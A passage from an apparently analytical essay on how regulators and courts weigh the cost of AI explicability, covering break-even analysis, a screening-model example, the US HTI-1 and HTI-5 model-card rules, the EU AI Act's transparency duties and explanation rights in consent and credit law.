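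Her main reason is that a price is the wrong kind of measure for dignity. A buyer who pays the price of a car owes the seller nothing more. But when an agency decides that protecting someone's dignity costs too much, Bayefsky thinks a "moral remainder" is left over. One objection is that an agency willing to spend a certain sum on dignity has priced it at that sum or more. She answers that saying dignity outweighs a cost expresses something different from saying what it is worth.

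This is a good reason for an agency to choose its words carefully, but its decisions still imply a price. A committee that picks the interpretable screening model gives up £12 worth of health per person, whether or not it says so.

Bayefsky's positive proposal is more useful. She asks agencies to state what kind of harm to dignity they mean and how serious it is in each setting, which she calls "qualitative specificity". Agencies that mention dignity usually do so only in a phrase. An analysis of air pollution, for example, described some deaths as "involving prolonged suffering and loss of dignity and personal control" without saying what the loss of dignity consisted of, and readers can't dispute a claim that vague.

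For the opaque screening model, an analyst might write that a woman whom the programme doesn't refer can't tell whether the model counted her mother's disease, and so doesn't know whether to ask for a correction. This is more specific than saying that patients have an interest in transparency, and it helps with the arithmetic because the analyst can look for the number of women in that position and use it as N.

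In *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, praises Bayefsky's article but worries that appeals to dignity could justify too many rules. He notes that pollution puts people in hospital, where they undergo undignified procedures, and that people maimed in car crashes lose dignity too. If agencies could cite such losses to save any rule that failed the ordinary cost-benefit test, "there would be little left of cost-benefit analysis". He also suspects that agencies can sometimes put a price on dignity.

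Bayefsky's demand for detail partly answers this, since an agency would have to say exactly which indignity a pollution limit prevents. But she sets no limit on how much can be given up to prevent a well-described harm. The description of the woman with the missing family history would be the same whether the interpretable model missed five or five hundred more people a year than the opaque one.

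### Sunstein's ways of limiting the guesswork

Break-even analysis supplies the missing sense of scale. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, gives the fullest defence of it. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, ran the White House office that reviews federal rules from 2009 to 2012. He argues that agencies have to decide even when they lack a value, and should therefore state how high the unpriced benefits would have to be. He suggests three ways to keep the judgement that follows from becoming arbitrary:

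- The agency may be able to set a lower or upper limit on the benefit. If wheelchair users would pay $200 a year for independent access to public toilets, for instance, that might serve as a lower limit.
- It can compare the break-even value with something that already has an accepted value, such as preventing a death.
- If neither is possible, it can say what information is missing and under what conditions the rule would be worth its cost. Sunstein calls this "conditional justification".

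The second method relies on the value of a statistical life. If people will pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 people will together pay $9 million to prevent one death. Bayefsky quotes an earlier example of Sunstein's in which a rule on access to buildings costs over $46 million a year for each of 200 people who benefit. That is about six times the $7 million to $8 million that agencies were then willing to spend to prevent a death, so the rule is hard to defend even if one values dignity highly. Bayefsky objects that this comparison puts at least a rough price on dignity. That is true, but an agency that makes no such comparison cannot answer Posner.

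Break-even analysis helps much less when the break-even value is neither very low nor very high, as in Sunstein's example of rear-view cameras. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required the cameras in new vehicles. It expected costs of $546 million to $620 million and priced benefits of $265 million to $396 million. On most reasonable assumptions, the unpriced benefits had to be worth at least $200 million for the rule to break even, which is about the value of preventing 22 more deaths at $9 million each.

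The Department noted that many victims are very young children, that the driver is sometimes the child's own parent, and that disabled and older people find it harder to protect themselves. It also mentioned easier parking. These considerations may well be worth $200 million, but no one could disprove an estimate of $100 million. The Department went ahead because its officials judged the total to be large enough.

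Sunstein accepts that even his three methods will fail in rare cases, and that regulators will then simply have to pick. Such cases may be more common for explicability, because almost nobody has measured what an explanation is worth and there are few accepted values to compare it with.

### People who care but are not affected

In the two Department of Justice rules, N was the number of victims or toilet visits. Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that agencies should also count people who are not directly affected but have a moral commitment to those who are. For example, if John suffers when dolphins suffer and would pay to protect them, the amount he would pay is a benefit of protecting them. Agencies have occasionally done something similar. The $310,000 figure for rape came from a survey of the general public, and the Department noted in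 its disability access analysis that the requirement's benefits would cover its costs if the average American without a disability valued it even slightly.

Posner and Sunstein argue that leaving this benefit out treats people's moral concerns as worthless, though they don't claim that it is the whole benefit or the main reason for protecting dolphins or prisoners. They also argue that leaving it out gives an agency no way to decide how strict a rule should be. The US Securities and Exchange Commission thought $5 billion was a reasonable cost for making companies disclose whether their minerals finance mass atrocities. Without some estimate of the benefit, nobody can say whether $50 billion would have been too much.

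Spreading the cost over the whole population makes break-even values very small. In a country of 40 million adults, the interpretable screening model would be worth its cost if each adult would pay 3p a year for everyone's screening results to come from a model people can follow. That seems an easy test to pass, but the same adults presumably also care about people whose disease the programme misses, and they might pay far more than 3p to find fifty more of them. NICE's threshold of £30,000 per QALY reflects what the health service could buy elsewhere and leaves out this kind of concern. An analyst who counts the public's moral commitment to explanation but not to finding disease will almost always favour the interpretable model.

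Posner and Sunstein recognize that the approach has no obvious stopping point, since people also have sadistic and exclusionary commitments. They would exclude commitments that the law rules out, as well as payments by people who hold a principle but lose nothing when others violate it. This second group would be hard to identify in a survey about AI. Someone who says that hospitals should explain their models may feel strongly about it or may only be agreeing with a reasonable statement.

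### £12 or £600 for an explanation

The break-even value of £12 per person screened assumes that everyone benefits from the explanation, but most people will probably read only the result. If 2% would ask to see the calculation and nobody else benefits from being able to, the whole £1.2 million has to come from 2,000 people, which is £600 each. The size of the performance gap changes both figures in proportion:

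| Extra people missed per year | QALYs given up | Break-even value per person screened | Break-even value if only 2% benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | £1.20 | £60 |
| 25 | 20 | £6 | £300 |
| 50 | 40 | £12 | £600 |
| 200 | 160 | £48 | £2,400 |

At £30,000 per QALY, £600 is equivalent to about a week of full health or, for a woman who can expect 20 more QALYs, a 1 in 1,000 chance of immediate death. Few people would accept that risk to understand how a score adds up their points, so if only those who ask will benefit, the analysis nearly settles the choice in favour of the opaque model. The same would be true for a gap of 200 people. The analysis would favour the interpretable model if the gap were five people and everyone valued the explanation a little, because £1.20 is equivalent to about 20 minutes of full health.

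The process-utility studies are too imprecise to show whether an explanation is worth more or less than £12. Either value of N is also defensible. People may value being able to ask for the calculation even if they never do, as they value a right of appeal, in which case all 100,000 benefit. Supporters of explicability will tend to choose the larger number and sceptics the smaller, and this choice alone changes the break-even value fiftyfold. Analysts should therefore show the break-even value for both, and say what evidence there is on how many people look at explanations when a programme offers them.

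A break-even test of a single option can also leave out a better one, such as using the interpretable model only for the 2,000 people who ask for it. On average, this would miss one case a year that the opaque model would have caught, a loss of 0.8 QALYs, or £24,000. The cost for each person who asked would be £12 instead of £600. Running two models would cost more, but even an extra £100,000 a year would raise the figure only to £62.

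Alternatively, the programme could keep the opaque model for everyone and offer those 2,000 people half an hour with a specialist nurse. At £40 each, this would cost £80,000. The nurse couldn't reconstruct the model's calculation, but could check that its inputs were correct, including the mother's disease, and discuss what to do next. For the interpretable model to break even, the part of the explanation that the nurse couldn't give would have to be worth £560 to each person.

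If a programme still wants to use the interpretable model for everyone, it could adopt Sunstein's conditional justification by announcing that it will do so for as long as yearly tests show that the model misses no more than ten people whom the opaque model would have found. That limit corresponds to £2.40 per person screened, so the programme would be implying that an explanation is worth at least that much to the average person. People could then argue that the figure is too high or too low.

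## How regulators have costed AI transparency

The US health department has twice estimated the cost of requiring developers to disclose facts about their AI models, and has reached opposite decisions. Its HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023, required disclosure. Its HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, ends that requirement from 28 December. Officials used the same estimates of developers' working hours both times, so something other than cost must explain the change.

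Both rules come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the health department that runs a certification programme for health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes, and nearly all general hospitals use certified software.

### Thirty-one facts about each tool

Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score, has had to give users 31 facts about it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data it learned from, and how well it performs. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-1, 2024), also made developers manage the risks of their tools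 and publish a summary of how they do so. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the 31-fact disclosure as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

People call this set of facts a model card or compare it to a nutrition label. Disclosing the facts does not explain an individual patient's result, so a developer can comply while using an opaque model, with no loss of accuracy.

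The terms officials use obscure this. In a letter opposing the removal, the California Department of Justice (2026) notes that ONC uses "explainability or interpretability" to mean that developers can explain in plain language how their models are intended to be used. By that definition, the opaque screening model would count as interpretable if its manufacturer explained its intended use in plain language.

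### What disclosure costs developers

ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposal that became HTI-5, uses the hours from HTI-1 to estimate how many hours developers would save without the AI provisions. It assumes that annual maintenance takes 12% of the hours needed to build the feature, and that removing the provisions would save 80% of those maintenance hours.

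| Hours per software product | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Building the whole feature, once | 2,200 | 4,600 |
| Maintenance saved each year | 211 | 442 |
| Updating the disclosed facts each year | 0 | 1,085 |
| Managing and reporting risks each year | 0 | 285 |
| Total saved each year | 211 | 1,812 |

Multiplying the total hours per product by 232 certified products and $139 an hour gives a saving of $6.8 million to $58.4 million a year, or about $29,000 to $252,000 per product. The hours for updating depend on how many predictive tools a developer supplies. The lower estimate assumes that no developer supplies any, and the upper one assumes that every product carries the maximum workload, so the true figure is probably well inside the range. Even in the upper estimate, updating the disclosed facts accounts for only $35 million, with $9 million for risk management and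 $14 million for general maintenance.

News reports of HTI-5 gave a much larger saving, about $1.5 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, including the one on predictive tools. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it is the present value of saving $108.1 million every year for ever, discounted at 7%. If ONC kept its earlier estimate for the AI provisions, which it removed as proposed, their share is:

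| | Saving per year | Present value at 7% | Share of the whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole final rule | $108.1 million | $1.55 billion | 100% |
| AI provisions, lower estimate | $6.8 million | $97 million | 6% |
| AI provisions, midpoint | $32.6 million | $466 million | 30% |
| AI provisions, upper estimate | $58.4 million | $835 million | 54% |

A reader who takes the $1.55 billion as the price of AI transparency overstates it by a factor of somewhere between 1.9 and 16.

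Developers had already paid to build the feature by the time the office proposed removing it. At the same wage, that cost comes to between $71 million and $148 million for 232 products, and repeal cannot recover it. Adopting the requirement in 2023, when developers still had to build everything, therefore required larger expected benefits than keeping it in 2026.

### The benefits that officials priced

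In HTI-1, the office put a dollar value on transparency by arguing that hospitals with better information would choose more accurate tools. It estimated the savings for two examples, sepsis and hospital admissions that good outpatient care could have prevented. It expected better detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to save up to $3 billion over ten years. By comparison, building the whole feature and running it for ten years would cost roughly $160 million to $770 million before discounting, using the wage and number of products in the later proposal.

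A hospital contributes to the $3 billion saving only if someone there reads the model card, sees that another tool detects more cases, and persuades the hospital to switch. Doctors must also act on the extra alerts early enough to help. The estimate of "up to" $3 billion therefore covers any saving from zero to that amount.

All of this value is instrumental, because it comes from better treatment. ONC also expected disclosure to promote fairness and increase public trust, but neither was among the two examples it priced. It barely considered patients' own interest in knowing how a tool works. The cards were for the software's users, who are mostly clinicians and hospital staff.

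### The grounds for removal

By December 2025 the office had concluded that its main assumption was wrong. ASTP/ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened a model card, or that the cards had led a hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on its own patients. It also objected that developers of certified software had to comply while other companies selling similar AI did not, and that the work was a burden that held back innovation. It added that the presidential orders HTI-1 had cited no longer applied, because President Trump had revoked them in January 2025.

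The proposal relied on developers for much of this. It cites a letter from the developers' trade body for the claim that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards. In that letter, the EHR Association (2026), which later welcomed several of the changes in the final rule, also called the uneven treatment of companies "simply unacceptable." Developers know their customers, but they also have a financial interest, since they save the $6.8 million to $58.4 million.

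The lack of evidence is a weaker argument against the cards than it sounds. They had been in use for less than a year, whereas the benefits estimated in HTI-1 were spread over ten. Hospitals also rarely publish papers about software they decided not to buy. But supporters had little evidence either, and a requirement that costs millions of dollars a year should eventually have some observable effect.

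### The objections, and how ONC answered them

Most people who commented on the AI provisions opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some said the office had looked for the wrong readers, because a nurse on shift was unlikely to study a model's training data, but the committees that choose, buy and monitor a hospital's software might.

California's attorney general made the most detailed case. In 2022 the state had begun asking hospitals how they dealt with racial bias in commercial algorithms. Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was fair, and said that important details were "shrouded behind proprietary walls". Their answers are good evidence that hospitals lacked information before HTI-1, but can't show that the cards supplied it, because the inquiry began more than two years before the cards existed.

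The California Department of Justice also cites a 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. They could say so without giving anything up, as could respondents in the surveys that asked people to rate explanations without mentioning accuracy. In 2025, 36 health systems adopted the coalition's own model cards, which is stronger evidence of demand. It also weakens the case for a legal requirement, since the health systems adopted the cards without one.

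The letter's best-known example of bias comes from a 2019 study of an algorithm that picked patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending as a measure of medical need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had less access to care and lower spending. A card stating that the tool predicted spending would have given a careful reader a clue to the bias. But the researchers had to compare the tool's scores with patients' actual health to show how many it had harmed.

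Nonalgorithmic gives a recent example of such checking. In a Medicare pilot in Texas, AI approved 62% of treatment requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. These figures came from records of decisions, which HTI-1's cards did not include. A hospital with a limited budget for oversight might learn more by recording how often its staff overrule a tool than by reading about the tool's training data.

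California also objected that the change would shift work onto hospitals. Federal law forbids hospitals to discriminate and requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability. The model cards gave them an easy way to do this. ONC answered in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for this same anti-discrimination rule and for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. ONC was therefore relying on hospitals to learn about their tools while no longer requiring developers to give them the information. Many of the tools also fall outside the FDA's device review.

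ONC acknowledged that transparency has value, but said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It didn't adopt California's suggestion to rewrite the cards to be more useful. A shorter card for purchasing committees, updated only when a tool changed, might have kept most of the benefit with a fraction of the 1,085 hours of work.

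### Break-even figures from the official costs

A break-even analysis of the requirement has to start from its annual cost of $6.8 million to $58.4 million, because repealing it can save only future costs.

| Possible benefit | Needed each year, lower cost | Needed each year, upper cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum saving HTI-1 expected from sepsis ($300 million a year) | 2% | 19% |
| Deaths prevented, at $9 million each | 1 | 7 |
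| Staff time saved at each of about 6,000 American hospitals | 8 hours | 70 hours |

The last row is the most useful because it doesn't require putting a value on transparency. The developer writes each card once for all its customers. Without a requirement, each hospital that wants the same facts has to ask for them, negotiate them into its contract, and ask again when the tool changes. It seems plausible that a large hospital with dozens of tools would spend 70 hours a year on this. A hospital that would never have asked saves nothing, so the comparison again depends on how many hospitals use the information.

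All three figures seem low enough to defend the requirement. The Department of Justice went ahead with its prison standards partly because nobody had shown that the small effect needed to justify them was unrealistic. ONC put the burden of proof on the other side, treating the cards' benefit as too small to matter because nobody had shown that they helped. If it had reasoned as the Department of Justice did, it could have kept the cards, since nobody has shown that a 2% share of the sepsis saving is unrealistic either.

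There is reason to apply a stricter test here, because prison staff must follow supervision standards, whereas a hospital can ignore a model card, and there was very little evidence that anyone used the cards. But a stricter test needs better evidence on both sides, and the office removed the cards without publishing how often people opened them.

Disclosure would add little to the cost of a screening programme. If a manufacturer charged the whole cost of disclosure for one product, estimated at up to $252,000 a year, to a programme that screens 100,000 people, it would come to between 29 cents and $2.52 per person. Replacing the opaque model with the interpretable one costs £12 worth of health per person. The American dispute is therefore about a much smaller cost than the one in the screening example, and people can support mandatory disclosure while rejecting mandatory interpretable models.

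### The European Commission's assessment

The European Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, in April 2021. The assessment focused on "high-risk" systems, which could endanger people's safety or fundamental rights. These include many medical devices. Developers of these systems would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, information for users, human oversight and accuracy.

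For an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements of its proposed AI Act would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, and organisations using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission put the total cost of meeting the requirements for all high-risk AI at €100 million to €500 million by 2025.

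A hospital system that screened 100,000 people would thus cost between €14,000 and €22,500 in its first year, or 14 to 23 cents per person. These sums cover all the requirements, so they overstate the cost of transparency alone. They also leave out any loss of performance, because a developer can meet the requirements with an opaque model.

The Commission did not put a money value on gains in fundamental rights. It described in words how the requirements would, for example, protect people from discrimination and help them to challenge decisions. But it did use cost to decide how widely to apply the requirements. The Commission rejected applying them to every AI system, whatever its risk, as disproportionate. Most of the benefit would come from a minority of systems, so extending the rules to the rest would add cost for little protection. This is a sensible way to use an unpriced benefit,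 because officials only have to judge where it is large and where it is small. However, it doesn't help them decide whether the requirements for high-risk systems should cost €7,000 or €70,000.

### Arithmetic, politics and doubts about use

| Decision | Costs in numbers | Benefits in numbers | Benefits in words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | €6,000–€7,000 per system, plus checks and oversight | None for fundamental rights | Protection of rights | Proposed the requirements |
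| HTI-1, 2023 | 2,200–4,600 hours per product, plus yearly work | Up to $3 billion over ten years from sepsis detection | Fairness, public trust | Adopted disclosure |
| HTI-5, 2026 | $6.8–$58.4 million a year saved, as proposed | None that the office still believed in | General value of transparency | Removed disclosure |

The Commission's assessment priced the law's costs but not the value of transparency, so its result depended on how much weight officials gave to that value. An official who cared little about fundamental rights could have accepted every euro figure in it and still rejected the law.

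It explains the American decisions less well. HTI-1's largest claimed benefit did have a dollar value, estimated at about four times the highest cost, but the requirement lost its protection when the office stopped believing the assumption behind that figure. Adding a dollar value for fairness or trust would probably not have saved it either, because an official who doubts that anyone reads the cards will also doubt that they increase trust.

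For comparison, the office also proposed in HTI-5 to remove all 13 of its criteria on privacy and security, such as encryption and access controls, which it estimated would save $4.1 million to $8.1 million a year. Commenters objected that hospitals would have to check for themselves that software was secure, and that small and rural hospitals had the least power to demand security in a contract. According to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, the office kept the criteria after most commenters opposed removing them.

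Much the same argument applied to the AI disclosures, which also had majority support, but the office removed them. Cost could explain some of the difference, since the AI provisions were more expensive at both ends of the range. Gayed, who approves of the rule, thinks the office was right to keep federal standards for security that buyers can't easily verify and to let the market decide how vendors explain their AI. But California's inquiry found that hospitals couldn't easily verify vendors' claims about AI either.

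Politics explains the difference better. HTI-1 cited President Biden's orders on racial equity and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked both and told agencies to review actions taken under the AI order. ASTP/ONC gave compliance with that instruction as a reason for removing the disclosures, although it had first proposed them more than six months before Biden issued the AI order. There was no comparable instruction against encryption. Another of Trump's orders made it policy to reduce what private companies spend on complying with federal rules, and removing a requirement serves that policy regardless of the requirement's benefits.

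The change of president probably explains why the office reopened the question and kept its position on AI. Politics can't be the whole explanation, though, because the office dropped 20 of the 34 removals it had first proposed, and comments evidently persuaded it on privacy. Doubts about use gave it a respectable reason that its opponents could not easily rebut without data. The missing price mattered less than either politics or these doubts.

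A regulator that wants a transparency rule to survive a change of government should collect evidence from the start that people use the disclosures. HTI-1 could have required developers to report each year how many times staff opened the model cards, and hospitals to note when a card changed a purchasing decision. A screening programme that offers explanations could record how many people ask for them and how many find a mistake.

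## Consent, dignity and explanation as legal requirements

ONC adopted its disclosure rule for its benefits, so it could drop the rule once it stopped believing in them. Other protections don't depend on whether they produce benefits. A surgeon needs a patient's consent whether or not asking for it makes anyone healthier. When lawmakers protect a value in this way, decision-makers must exclude every option that violates it and compare benefits only among the rest. A law that allowed only interpretable models in screening would exclude the opaque model regardless of the 50 extra people it finds.

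### Consent to treatment

The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) is the leading British judgment on consent. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, gave birth in a Scottish hospital in 1999. Her obstetrician didn't tell her about the 9% to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis. The obstetrician thought the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small, and that women who knew about shoulder dystocia would all ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulder became stuck, his oxygen supply failed during the 12 minutes before delivery, and he was born with cerebral palsy.

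The Scottish courts rejected the claim because responsible doctors might also have kept silent. The Supreme Court abandoned that test and held that an adult of sound mind is entitled to decide which treatment to have, so a doctor must take reasonable care to tell her about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in her position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The judges added that percentages alone don't determine whether a risk is material.

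The judges also considered the duty's possible drawbacks. Doctors might not have time for these conversations, might practise more defensively, and might find it harder to predict the result of a lawsuit. The judges gave a practical answer to each objection, though they accepted that the law would become somewhat less predictable. But their main answer was that "respect for the dignity of patients requires no less". They did not estimate how much time or money the duty would take.

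The exceptions show that the law still sometimes weighs consent against health. A doctor may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, and may treat an unconscious patient who needs urgent care. The judges ruled that the first exception doesn't let a doctor withhold information merely because the patient might choose badly, but they left its exact scope open. Words such as "material" and "reasonable" also leave room for judgement. The consent requirement is firm in ordinary cases partly because the law already exempts the cases in which insisting on it would do most harm.

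If the obstetrician had told Montgomery about the risk, she would probably have had a caesarean and her son would have been born unharmed. Respect for her choice and concern for the baby's health were therefore both reasons to tell her, so her case didn't test how much health it is worth giving up for consent.

Consent also differs from a rule that requires interpretable models. A patient can decline to hear about the risks, and if she refuses treatment, she mostly risks her own health. Under an interpretable-only rule, a woman who preferred the more sensitive model couldn't have it, and the fifty people whose disease went undetected would not have agreed to the risk. The principle behind consent supports offering people a choice of model more than it supports choosing the interpretable one for everybody.

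The duty in *Montgomery* concerns risks and alternatives, not how a model works, and the UK Supreme Court warned doctors against "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she can't be expected to grasp. A woman deciding whether to attend screening might well attach significance to the chance that the programme will miss her disease and the existence of a model that misses fewer cases. A court might not extend the duty to a model the programme doesn't offer. But a programme that chose the interpretable model out of respect for patients would have good reason to tell them about the extra 1 in 2,000 risk.

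### Sweden's ranking of values

Sweden's parliament went further in 1997 by ranking the values that should guide priorities in health care. Its ethical platform has three principles, in this order:

- Human dignity: all people have equal worth and the same right to care, whatever their personal characteristics or position in society.
- Need and solidarity: more resources should go to those whose needs are greatest.
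- Cost-effectiveness: the cost of care should be reasonable in relation to the gain in health and quality of life.

The government's bill said that severe diseases should come before milder ones even when treating them costs much more. It would have used cost-effectiveness only to compare treatments for the same disease.

In the platform, dignity mainly rules out certain reasons for giving a patient lower priority. A hospital can't move a patient down its waiting list because she is old, poor or unemployed. Since everyone has equal dignity, the principle doesn't tell the hospital whom to treat first, and officials can usually satisfy it without narrowing their choice of treatments. But it can lead them to undercount a treatment's benefits. TLV, the agency that decides which medicines the state subsidises, has generally left patients' future earnings out of its main calculation because counting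 them would favour people who work. A drug that gets people back to work therefore looks less valuable than in a full cost-benefit analysis.

In practice, the two lower principles aren't strictly ranked. If need always came before cost-effectiveness, no price would be too high for a drug that helped the sickest patients even slightly. TLV instead accepts a higher cost per QALY for more severe diseases. Svensson, Nilsson and Arnberg studied its decisions from 2005 to 2011 and estimated that a drug had an even chance of approval at roughly €80,000 per QALY for less severe diseases and €110,000 for severe ones. The ratio of about 1.4 lies between NICE's two severity weights of 1.2 and 1.7. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare also combines severity, benefit and cost-effectiveness when it ranks treatments from 1 to 10 in its clinical guidelines.

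Dignity in this platform means equal worth, which doesn't obviously include being given reasons for a test result. If Swedish officials extended it to require interpretable models, they would have to accept any loss of health, however large, because dignity ranks above the other principles. The ranking has been workable because the dignity principle excludes bad reasons, but an interpretability requirement would also exclude uninterpretable models that can detect disease.

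### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act contains two duties on explanation. They don't bind the NHS, but a screening programme in an EU country would have to consider both.

Article 13 sets out what the manufacturer must tell the organisation using a high-risk system, which the Act calls the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Its instructions must state its purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also describe, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, which suggests that lawmakers expected some systems to have no such ability. The opaque screening model could probably comply, because published test results would let a hospital interpret its scores without knowing how the model calculated them.

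Under *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a person can demand an explanation of a decision that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A bank could meet this requirement by telling an applicant that it uses a model to score applications, that it refuses anyone below a certain score, and that the applicant's debts and missed payments counted against them. It is unclear from the wording how much of the model's reasoning counts as a "main element", but the article doesn't require a model that people can follow.

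The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to systems in Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, policing and credit scoring, and excludes one category on that list, critical infrastructure. Medical devices come under Annex I, which covers regulated products, so a patient whom a screening device doesn't refer would probably have no right to an explanation, while someone refused a loan would.

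An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Article 13 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before then.

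The amending law's preamble gives cost as one reason for the delay. Technical standards and national authorities were late, and keeping the original date risked making compliance too expensive. Lawmakers therefore weighed the duties against their cost, even though they described the level of protection as unchanged. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the core obligations survived and that the change took about nine months from proposal to law.

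If a manufacturer sells one unit of a system before the new date, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint critique by digital rights groups, objects that the exemption rewards companies for selling before the deadline. The exemption also gives companies a reason to postpone improvements, since a system upgraded to find more disease could then have to meet all the requirements.

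The European Union also allowed the Commission to limit Article 13 and several other duties for regulated products where product law already protects people equally well. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027, a year before Article 13 starts to apply to medical devices. A hospital therefore can't yet tell which transparency rules its screening device will have to meet.

### Reasons for refusing credit

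European courts have done more to define an explanation in credit disputes than in medical ones. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

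The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a company that makes an automated decision about a customer must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. This right, like consent, therefore involves some weighing of interests.

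The ruling doesn't exclude opaque models, because a company can change one input, run the model again and report the new result. A screening programme that refers anyone whose risk is above 5% could do the same. It might tell a woman that the model put her risk at 4% but would have put it at 7% if her record had included her mother's disease. She would then know what to correct, and the programme would lose no QALYs. Unlike a SHAP breakdown, this explanation comes from rerunning the model, so it accurately describes what the model would have done. But many different changes might have altered the result, and the programme decides which ones to report.

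The GDPR right covers only decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement. In an earlier case, the court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Software that decides on its own who needs no further tests might therefore be covered, while a programme in which a radiologist reads every scan probably would not. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an argument that Article 86 may have little practical effect alongside the GDPR right. Article 86 does, however, cover decisions that a person makes with a model's help.

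Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and provide specific reasons, either straight away or on request. The lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary on the regulation, lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, but they are expected to name it even if the applicant can't see its connection with creditworthiness, as with the age of a car.

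In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act against many lenders, said that a lender can't use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for not giving reasons for its credit decisions. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons is in the Act itself, so only Congress can remove it.

The duty excludes a model only if the lender can't accurately identify the main factors behind a refusal. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) reports that financial firms now routinely use post hoc methods such as SHAP with complex models. These methods give approximate explanations, so a lender that relies on them may name the wrong factors. A strict court could find that the lender had broken the law, and the cheapest way to comply might then be a simpler model.

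| Requirement | Who receives the account | Status in December 2026 | Does it exclude opaque models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | No, if the organisation can interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected (Annex III systems only) | Formally applies, with uncertain effect before December 2027 | No |
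| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | The person affected by an automated decision | In force | No, if the organisation can explain how it used the data |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The applicant refused credit | In force | Only if the lender can't identify its real reasons |

### The price of a requirement

None of these laws would force a programme to choose the interpretable screening model. A stricter law could, and its cost is easy to calculate. Let H(m) be the QALYs that model m gains, and E(m) a measure of how well people can follow it. The law sets a minimum, e, and the programme chooses the model that solves:

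maximise H(m), subject to E(m) ≥ e

Call the best model that meets the condition mₑ, and the best model without it m\*. If they cost the same, k is the value of a QALY and N is the number of people screened:

implied price per person = k × (H(m\*) − H(mₑ)) / N

In the screening example, the requirement costs £30,000 × (440 − 400) / 100,000, or £12 per person. A legislature that knows this and keeps the requirement is treating an explanation as worth at least £12, and possibly much more, to the average person. If nobody has measured the performance gap, the requirement still costs £12, but we can't infer from it how much the legislature values explanations.

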